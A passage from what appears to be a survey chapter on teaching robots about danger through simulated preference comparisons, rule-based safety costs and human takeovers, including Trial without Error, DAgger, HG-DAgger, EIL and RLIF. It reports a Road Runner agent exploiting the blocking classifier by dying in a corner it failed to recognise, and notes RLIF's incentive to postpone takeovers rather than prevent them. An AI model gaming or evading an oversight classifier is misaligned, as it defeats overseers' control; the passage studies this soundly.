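Only the first pair can tell the candidates apart, and only the working formula ranks it above the identical clips.

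Sadigh proves a limit on the loss from choosing the best pair one question at a time rather than planning ahead. The method needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95% as much volume. The proof does not cover errors in the search or in the sampling of candidate weights.

### Ten questions for each driver

In the first experiments, a program with hidden weights answered the questions. The method recovered those weights faster than methods that drew scenarios at random or picked the best pair from a ready-made set. Its advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the algorithms could choose feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that produced them. Composing questions from scratch therefore seems to help mainly because there are so many ways to drive through a scene.

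Sadigh then asked each participant ten questions, starting from a reference set of weights. Participants rated driving from the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights on a seven-point scale, and preferred the learned version. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh blames on the features and the simulator. The study also didn't compare the learned weights with the reference ones, so it is hard to tell how much the ten answers contributed.

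Sadigh notes that a synthesised scenario can make people choose between two bad outcomes, which ordinary driving data rarely do. The choice between the verge and the cyclist is an example.

### People still compare simulated driving

Researchers still use comparisons of simulated driving, though often to study things other than accidents. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learns rewards for fast, aggressive and timid driving in GT7, a realistic racing simulator. It also uses a weighted sum of features, and learns only the weights relevant to each style. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared 15 random pairs of videos from the driving simulator CARLA, and their beliefs about the car's abilities affected their answers. Every video showed legal driving, so the study collected no judgements of crashes.

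In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) came closer to a safety question. They showed people 350 pairs of runs by a simulated off-road robot with obstacles in its way, and had them choose the better run and tick reasons such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter path. The network learns to predict these reasons as a second task, which is meant to help it detect the features that people care about, whereas DROPJ uses a reason to change how much a preference counts.

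Nayak and colleagues also tried smoothing, which penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. They added the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written task reward and trained policies on the sum. Three annotators then compared runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, weight 0.2 |
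|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences with smoothing | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but smoothing alone helped at least as much on both measures. Smoothing may be a poor choice for learning about danger, though, because it discourages sudden drops like the one in the pavement robot's true reward. In this experiment, the hand-written reward already included a large penalty for collisions, so the reward model didn't have to learn one. The simulator was two-dimensional, and Nayak and colleagues did not test the policy on a physical robot.

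### Rules instead of labels

When engineers can write down what counts as an accident, a program can label the behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They staged hazards in simulated homes, drawing on 150,000 indoor scenes, and wrote a rule to detect each kind of accident. One rule covers collisions with objects the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Others cover getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed items and touching dangerous equipment.

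Each violation costs 1 point. Training looks for the policy with the highest task reward $J_r$ whose average total cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

In practice, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda J_c$ from the reward, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit $b$ and lowering it when the cost is below. This avoids having to guess a fixed penalty, which caused trouble for the pavement robot earlier, but somebody still has to choose $b$.

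In simulation, total cost across three household tasks was 84% lower than with an earlier method that trained only for success, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. A policy trained in plain one-room scenes without the staged hazards had a cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 65% on a navigation task, compared with 1.9 and 87% for the full method.

To check whether the policy had learned more than the original rules, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new kinds of unsafe behaviour. Costs on these also fell sharply. But the original rules already caught at least 95% of the violations in every new category, so this was a weak test of whether the policy would avoid unfamiliar dangers.

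The rules also deduct 1 point for every accident, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. People's comparisons could supply the missing weights, as in the choice between the verge and the cyclist.

Like the guarantees for offline methods, $b$ limits only an average, and Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the earlier method's cost. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft goal and enforces no boundary while the robot acts. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates the states from which a robot can still stay safe, then trains it to pursue its task within that region and to recover near the edge. It cut safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. A vision-language model scored safety from images, so the method needed neither manual cost labels nor human comparisons.

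Zhang and colleagues tested their policy outside simulation on one task, picking up an object with a two-armed robot. They first adjusted the simulator's physics to match the robot, and used separate software to turn camera images into object positions. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos. The test shows that transfer is possible, but they give no success rates or accident counts, so it is unclear how often transfer fails.

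### Tornadoes, elephants and wrong-way trucks

Driving companies simulate dangerous events on a much larger scale. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, describes a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive worlds. Waymo's engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights and other road users' behaviour, or describe a scene in words. Their examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The simulator generates camera images and lidar, the laser measurements the cars use to judge distance.

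Waymo's model is a learned simulator that engineers can control, so it combines features of both approaches. Older simulators often reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions, which works well until the simulated car strays too far from the original route and the images become distorted. Waymo's model generates the parts of the scene that the cameras didn't record. NVIDIA describes a similar system, OmniDreams, which can show a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight. Waymo's model draws on a huge collection of videos, so it can show events that no Waymo car has encountered, though a model's errors may be hardest to spot in such scenes.

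Waymo presents all this as a way to prepare and test its driving software, and does not describe collecting human judgements. A test needs a criterion set in advance, such as whether the car hit anything, which a program can then apply to millions of clips. Preference queries are for cases without such a criterion.

The same clip can serve both purposes. Waymo gives the example of replaying a drive in which the car yielded and checking whether it could safely have been more assertive. The simulator can show whether this would have caused a collision, but if the car would have missed a pedestrian by 40 cm, someone still has to decide whether that was acceptable.

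### Right about the clip, wrong about the pavement

A person can label a simulated scene correctly and still mislead the robot. Suppose the robot swerves onto a simulated verge that is firm and dry, then stops, and the person rates the clip as safe. The robot learns from that rating, swerves onto a real verge after rain, and slides into the road.

The damage this does depends on what the reward model learns from the label. The lesson that touching a pedestrian is terrible holds on any surface, but the lesson that swerving onto the verge is safe fails when the grass is wet. Labels on outcomes should therefore transfer better than labels on manoeuvres, but a policy trained in the simulator may still take actions whose real outcomes differ from the simulated ones.

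One response is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, weight and lighting between simulated runs, so the policy has to cope with both wet and dry grass. But a policy can do well on average and still fail in the version closest to reality. If the robot slides into the road on 5% of simulated surfaces, its average safety cost may be within the limit, but it could slide every time if the real surface is like one of those.

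*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality into the safety limit. It reports that its policies remained safe and performed well on two real robotic platforms. However, *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that caution in the form of very wide randomisation produces robust but inefficient behaviour, and proposes letting the policy adapt safely to the real machine after transfer.

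The other reply is to copy real scenes into the simulator. *GSWorld* (2025) does this for a robot arm by building photorealistic 3D scenes. On four tasks, such as stacking cans and pouring sauce, one policy succeeded 50% of the time in reality and 41% in simulation, while another succeeded 55% of the time in reality and 43.5% in simulation. Success rates were too low in simulation, but they put the two policies in the right order. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) also builds simulated scenes from recordings of real ones, but it checks agreement with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

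### How well do results transfer?

Larger comparisons often find close agreement between simulation and reality. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real attempts at picking up objects. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but less certain because there were fewer real attempts. *H2RBench* (2026) found correlations of 0.97 for policies trained on robot data alone and 0.89 for policies that also learned from human demonstrations. A high correlation means that policies that do better in simulation tend to do better in reality, but their success rates in the two could still be far apart. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compared the scores themselves and found small gaps on a wide range of tasks. For example, sorting fruit scored 1.00 in reality and 0.90 in simulation, and folding cloth scored 0.30 and 0.33.

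*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reported a much less favourable result. Rankings of nine models in simulation correlated with their rankings in reality at only 0.18 to 0.58, and every model did worse in reality. The gap was smallest on tasks that tolerated imprecision and largest on those that required exact alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes. This matters for safety because collisions also involve contact. A person labelling a collision may need to know only that it happened, which is easier to simulate than its force. But judging whether a nudge would knock over an elderly pedestrian requires knowing the force too.

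These studies also measure how often robots complete tasks, not how often they hurt anyone. Many of the comparisons in *Genie Sim Benchmark* used 50 real attempts. A robot that had no collisions in 50 real attempts could still have a true collision rate as high as about 6%. Good agreement on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that a simulator predicts rare accidents.

The people in a simulator may be harder to model accurately than the physics. Sadigh fitted a reward function to a human driver's behaviour and calculated how wrong it could be before an autonomous car relying on it failed to avoid a collision. The limit was an error of 0.11 in the human driver's total reward for a lane change, but only 0.025 at a junction. Sadigh used 100 comparisons by a person to choose 0.1 as a plausible bound on the error, which is within the limit for the lane change but four times the limit for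 the junction.

Engineers can measure how a wheel grips wet grass on an empty verge, but they would have to cause a near miss to measure how pedestrians react to one.

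## Letting the policy act while a person can take control

A robot can learn by running its policy in the real world while a person watches, much as a learner driver practises on real roads beside an instructor who can brake. When something is about to go wrong, the person overrides the policy and controls the robot for a time (a takeover).

This approach doesn't rely on a simulator being accurate, because the policy encounters real pedestrians, who may step aside or freeze, and a verge that is as slippery as it really is. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the ones where safety matters most. As the policy changes, the feedback also continues to reflect its current behaviour. With someone ready to step in, the policy can go closer to danger than anyone would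 otherwise allow. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) argue in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that a machine can then learn how to get out of risky states, which demonstrations of good behaviour rarely show.

Suppose an operator walks behind the pavement robot with a joystick. The reward model still predicts $10 - g$, so the robot heads straight for a pedestrian, and the operator takes over at a gap of 0.6 m. Nobody gets hurt, and the designers have their first evidence that the reward model is wrong about close passes. They still have to turn that evidence into a reward, and they depend on the operator's timing, which can vary a good deal. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each, and more than half of the chosen takeover moments differed by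 over a third of a second.

### Vetoing one action at a time

Saunders and colleagues tested an early version of this idea. They wanted an agent to learn a task without taking a single catastrophic action, meaning one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. A car that drives too slowly while it learns is tolerable, but a car that hits a pedestrian is not. Their scheme has six steps:

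1. In state $s$, the agent proposes an action $a$.
2. The overseer allows the action or blocks it.
3. If the overseer blocks it, a safe action $a^*$ replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ instead of the usual reward.
4. The computer records the state, the proposed action and the overseer's decision.
5. After a few hours, a neural network learns from these records to predict which actions the overseer would block.
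6. The overseer leaves, and this classifier does the blocking from then on.

What happens at each step of training is therefore

$$(\text{action taken}, \text{reward}) = \begin{cases} (a, \; R(s,a)) & \text{if allowed} \\ (a^*, \; r^*) & \text{if blocked} \end{cases}$$

Blocking an action prevents the harm, and the penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing it. The classifier scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the designers can start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent can learn the task.

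Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received a large penalty for catastrophic actions but were not blocked from taking them, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In the game Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting these actions only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. The classifier therefore has to keep running for as long as the agent keeps learning.

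### Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as catastrophic. They picked events that a person could avert at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw each game for about four and a half hours at reduced speed. The classifier then replaced them for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

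| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Another action of the agent's choice | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

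Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so having no catastrophes in two of the games is impressive. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But whether an action is dangerous in Pong depends on little more than the paddle's height.

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, and an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The classifier at first blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned instead to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The researchers think this position looked too different from the training examples for the classifier to recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to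 the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

This is another case of reward exploitation, except that the agent exploits a classifier instead of a reward model, and the classifier's labels were collected only while the agent was inexperienced. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back whenever the agent's behaviour shifts. That should help, but the overseer would then have to remain available after the first four and a half hours.

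### How many hours of watching?

To find out whether the scheme could work on harder tasks, Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time it needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

$C$ is the total time the person spends watching, and $t_{\text{human}}$ is the average time they take to judge one observation. $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. The ratio $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch for each of those examples.

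In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier learned from 120 examples. The total is $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours. Each example takes longer to collect as the policy gets safer. The researchers doubt that anyone can judge an observation in less than 0.1 seconds, so faster judgements would cut the time by a factor of eight at most, which is not enough.

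Penalties can also keep the agent away from places where the classifier still needs examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went under the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. This works only if the designers can choose the starting state.

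In Montezuma's Revenge, walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe, and the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per observation, as in Pong, it would take about two and a half years of nonstop oversight. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied worlds.

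They also proposed ways to reduce the supervision needed, some of which conflict. Agents that learn from less data would need less supervision overall, but they would also stop attempting catastrophes sooner, leaving the classifier with fewer examples. An agent that sought out catastrophes early would lower $\rho$, but on a real pavement the operator would have to prevent many more collisions.

They also proposed having the agent learn a model of the world. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and the other with water. The agent learned a simulator from 50 episodes of random movement and used it for model predictive control over the next 150. A conventional agent then started from the successful runs of this stage and learned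 by trial and error for 1,000 more episodes. A person blocked dangerous moves for the first 1,000 steps, and a classifier took over after that.

| Training method | Catastrophes, fire | Catastrophes, water |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 162 | 188 |
| Trial and error with blocking | 54 | 157 |
| Learned simulator without blocking | 49 | 100 |
| Learned simulator with blocking | 7 | 22 |

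The simulator and the blocking each helped, and together they helped much more. Planning also seems to have given the classifier better examples. In the water world, with 2,000 steps of human decisions, a classifier trained on the planning agent's behaviour predicted the person's choices with 100% accuracy, compared with 86% for one trained on a conventional agent's. For the main comparison, Prakash and colleagues used classifiers trained on only 1,000 steps, to make differences between the methods easier to see. This partly explains why catastrophes remained. Even so, the agent entered the fire seven times in the fire world, which has only 16 squares.

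### Correcting a policy without controlling it

A person's corrections can also teach a policy directly. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, with no reward model involved. The difficulty, as with the policies that Verma and colleagues trained to copy safe recordings, is that small errors add up. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in states from the expert's demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on its total cost $J$ over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

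$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that copies them. The error can grow with $T^2$ because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ later steps. Doubling the length of a drive could therefore quadruple the error.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's corrections in states that the policy reaches:

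1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy them.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

This resembles the loop that Christiano and colleagues later used for rewards, except that the expert supplies an action instead of a judgement. After enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy with

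$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states visited during training, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes charge straight afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. But no expert can undo a collision. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is as weak as before.

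DAgger worked well in video games, where the expert's answers could come from a program or a player at no risk. A real machine made the third step much harder. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees. While the policy flew the drone, a pilot moved a joystick to show what the drone should have done. The computer recorded these movements but didn't carry them out.

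The pilot couldn't see the effect of a command, so they struggled to judge how far to push the stick and tended to turn too sharply. The researchers added a line to the camera picture to show roughly where the command would have sent the drone. The pilot's corrections also came late because the drone might suddenly turn towards a tree, so the researchers let the pilot label the flight afterwards from a recording played at a third of real speed.

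Slow replay can't prevent a crash, so Ross and colleagues also allowed the pilot to take over or force an emergency landing. DAgger requires labels on every state the policy reaches, but the recordings now ended before most crashes could happen. They note that the guarantee still holds as long as a policy that stays within the safe region can be learned.

The missing states matter more for reward learning. If an operator always stops the pavement robot at 0.6 m, the robot never completes a swerve towards the cyclist, so nobody can compare the result with that of a swerve onto the verge unless a simulator shows both.

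After three rounds of training, the drone flew an average of about 40 m between failures in dense forest, where the pilot managed about 80 m. That was good for 2012, but a car can't learn this way because the method depends on crashes doing little harm, as when a light drone on a tether hits a branch.

### Letting the driver decide

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why DAgger is awkward for a human driver. People steer by constantly adjusting to how the car responds, but when the policy is in control, turning the wheel does nothing. Another version of DAgger carries out the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the policy's action otherwise, so control can switch at every time step. The car then seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by correcting too hard. In both versions, a partly trained policy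 drives the car for some or all of the time.

HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning the person decides when to take over. The policy drives until the person thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes the wheel, returns the car to safety and hands back control when ready. The dataset consists of the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these recoveries, so the person has full control while producing labels.

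The method also tries to learn what the driver considers unsafe. It trains several neural networks to choose the steering angle and speed, and defines the policy's doubt as

$$d = \sqrt{v_{\text{steer}}^2 + v_{\text{speed}}^2}$$

where each $v$ is the variance of the networks' answers. If the variances are 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05. The computer records the doubt at the start of each takeover, and the threshold $\tau$ is the average over the last quarter of takeovers, when the policy most resembles the finished one. States with more doubt than $\tau$ count as unsafe.

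Using an average to set the threshold is questionable. If there are eight takeovers and the last two happen at doubts of 0.04 and 0.06, the threshold is 0.05, so the state with a doubt of 0.04 counts as safe even though the driver took over in it.

Even so, the threshold separated safer states from riskier ones in simulation, where a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues started a trained policy in states on either side of the threshold. The car collided once every 1,650 m on average when it started below the threshold, compared with once every 133 m when it started above. It also left the road 20 times as often when it started above. The researchers used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but they suggested that a later system could use it to hand control to a more cautious driver.

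HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than DAgger in these simulations. All the methods started with 10,000 labels from demonstrations and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as $\beta$ fell and the policy took control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent lag made the driver's labels worse.

They then trained and tested policies on a real car, but the stationary cars in its way existed only in simulation. One person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver monitored the car. Each method drove the car for about a kilometre in total.

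| Method | Collisions with simulated cars | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for firm conclusions. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would have a 37% chance of completing a kilometre without a collision. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

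Goecks and colleagues found that takeovers work best after some ordinary demonstrations. Four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. After 10 demonstrations and 10 flights in which a person could take over, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time, compared with 76% after 20 demonstrations. The combination also used 38% less human data. Takeovers alone worked worst, because the drone started out moving randomly and took much longer to learn a stable descent.

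### Training on real robots

These early systems mostly learned in simulation or from a few simple measurements. Since then, takeovers have made it practical to train robots directly on hardware. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that robot arms reached a 100% success rate on nearly all of its tasks within one to two and a half hours of real-world training. The tasks included inserting a memory stick into a computer and assembling a timing belt. People stepped in less often and for much less time as training went on, while policies trained with HG-DAgger continued to need frequent corrections. This is partly because reinforcement learning, unlike imitation methods such as HG-DAgger, can improve on the person's technique.

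Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) introduced PVP4Real, which is closer to the pavement robot, in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, without a hand-written reward. The robot imitates the person's actions during takeovers and learns that the actions the person overrode were bad. A training run lasted 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

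In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, using only its camera and depth images. Some people walked directly across its path. The supervisor could take over with a joystick. Peng and colleagues then tested the robot 20 times on each part of the task. For comparison, they trained a second policy to copy about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations.

| Test | Copying demonstrations | PVP4Real |
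|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when a person suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

These results are striking for seven minutes of supervision, though a 90% success rate means the robot hit something or got stuck in 2 of its 20 attempts to pass a walking person. Peng and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor took over or whether the robots hit anything during training. The results therefore show that a robot can learn quickly from takeovers, but not how safe the training was.

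*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about takeovers, for a vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University's campus. A driver could take over at any time by using the wheel, the pedals or a button. The untrained vehicle moved almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, and the driver took over frequently. Takeovers then became rarer until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced more complicated scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Takeovers rose briefly and fell again, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route alone. The researchers say the full 100,000 steps took about two hours, although at ten steps per second they would take nearly three. They don't give a count of real collisions either.

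They did count collisions in simulation, where a person supervised using a steering wheel. The table compares their method, H-DSAC, with a person driving throughout and with DSAC, the trial-and-error algorithm it builds on.

| Who was driving | Steps | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC alone | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 |
| H-DSAC with a person ready to take over | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 |
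| A person throughout | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

Supervision cut the collision rate to about a twelfth, close to the person's own rate, but 32 collisions still happened while somebody was watching. People may drive more carelessly in a simulator than on a campus, so the rate there was probably lower, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

### Has the labour problem gone away?

People now spend less time in control. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot learned to fit window units into openings with 2 mm to spare on each side. It reached 100% success after three hours of training, with only 12 to 15 minutes of human control.

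But Saunders and colleagues' formula counts the time spent watching as well as the time spent in control. An installer who has to decide when to step in presumably has to watch for most of the three hours. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that having to watch constantly still limits how long and how widely people can train robots, because supervisors are expensive and get tired.

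The recent systems also solve a different problem from the one Saunders and colleagues worked on. They train a policy until it does its task well, which can take very few steps. Saunders and colleagues wanted a classifier that would never miss a catastrophe, and that requires examples of rare dangers. If a cyclist swerves into the delivery robot's path once in every 10,000 steps, a training run of 2,000 steps has only an 18% chance of including at least one swerve. Somebody would have to watch the robot for about 67 hours to see 120 swerves, the number of examples the Pong classifier used.

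## Learning a reward signal from takeovers

Takeovers are slow to collect, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each one. Suppose the operator follows the pavement robot for two minutes without touching the joystick. The robot then drifts towards a pedestrian, and the operator takes over when the gap is 0.6 m and steers it away. The timing suggests that the robot had just done something wrong, and the steering shows what the operator would have done instead. The operator also left the robot alone for the first two minutes, so its driving until then was presumably acceptable.

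HG-DAgger learns only from the operator's steering, so it can produce a robot that recovers well from mistakes it keeps making. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example where a policy copies every correction perfectly and still needs rescuing every time. The pavement robot could likewise approach each pedestrian until it is 0.6 m away, then turn away exactly as the operator did. To keep its distance, it also has to learn from when the operator stepped in.

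### Scoring the moments before a takeover

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses all three kinds of information. It gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a cost $Q(s,a)$, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. The supervisor's behaviour puts constraints on these costs:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{while the supervisor leaves the robot alone} \\ Q(s,a) &> B && \text{shortly before a takeover} \\ Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') && \text{when the supervisor chooses } a \text{ instead of } a' \end{aligned}$$

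$B$ is a threshold between acceptable and bad driving. Training penalises each cost in proportion to how far it violates its constraint.

The designers have to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Suppose the pavement robot starts 1 m away and moves 10 cm closer at each step until the operator takes over at 0.6 m. If the last two steps before the takeover count as bad, the robot learns that being 0.7 or 0.8 m away is unacceptable. If the last four count as bad, it also learns to avoid passing at 1 m, even though nobody minds that distance. In both cases it adopts the operator's safety margin and never learns that 0.5 m is the best gap.

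The constraints also don't measure how bad a mistake is. Once a cost is above $B$, they don't require training to raise it further, so a collision can end up with the same cost as a wobble. Spencer and colleagues accept this because they only want driving good enough that the supervisor doesn't intervene.

They first tested EIL in simulation, with a program as the supervisor. EIL needed less supervisor control than HG-DAgger or DAgger to reach the same performance. When the program stepped in at the slightest fault, it did most of the driving itself, and when it hardly ever stepped in, the policy learned little.

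A person then supervised a real one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a sharp right turn. The table gives the number of steps each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and then measurements of the finished policies.

| Driver | Steps under human control | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
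| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| The person | | | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

A policy that only copied demonstrations was still colliding after 1,680 steps. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner than EIL, but it weaved from side to side because most of its data came from abrupt recoveries. EIL drove more smoothly. But it treats everything the supervisor tolerates as equally acceptable, so it passed closer to obstacles than HG-DAgger did, and much closer than the supervisor chose to.

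EIL also depends on a consistent supervisor. In a version of Car Racing, the supervising program often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human supervisor to have a similar effect.

### A penalty for causing a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns the timing of takeovers into a reward. The action just before a takeover gets −1 and every other action gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total reward, so nobody has to decide how many earlier steps to penalise.

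Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) starts from the idea that people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid the situation altogether.

The table shows RLIF applied to a six-step episode in which the operator takes over from the pavement robot at step 5. Each step's value is its own reward plus the discount, 0.9, times the value of the next step.

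| Step | Gap | Who is driving | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | policy | 0 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 0.9 m | policy | 0 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 m | policy | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0.7 m | policy | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.6 m | operator | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7 m | operator | 0 | 0 |

The value at step 1 is $-0.9^3 \approx -0.73$. If the designers instead penalised the action the policy was attempting at step 5, the −1 would come one step later and the value at step 1 would be $-0.9^4 \approx -0.66$.

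This episode lowers the value of being 1 m away, although that distance was harmless. Other episodes can correct this. If only one in ten episodes that pass through a 1 m gap leads to this takeover, the average value there is about −0.07. RLIF therefore needs many episodes to identify which step caused the takeover.

The discount also makes later takeovers count less. A penalty 20 steps away lowers the current value by only 0.12, so a policy can improve its score by postponing a takeover instead of preventing it. Luo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 in their experiments, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

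### A poor driver can be a good judge

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with supervising programs of varying skill. Some programs took over at random, while others took over when a separate value function, which estimates how well things will go after each action, rated the policy's action clearly below the supervisor's. For the walking robot, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and for the robot hand turning a pen, the scores are success rates.

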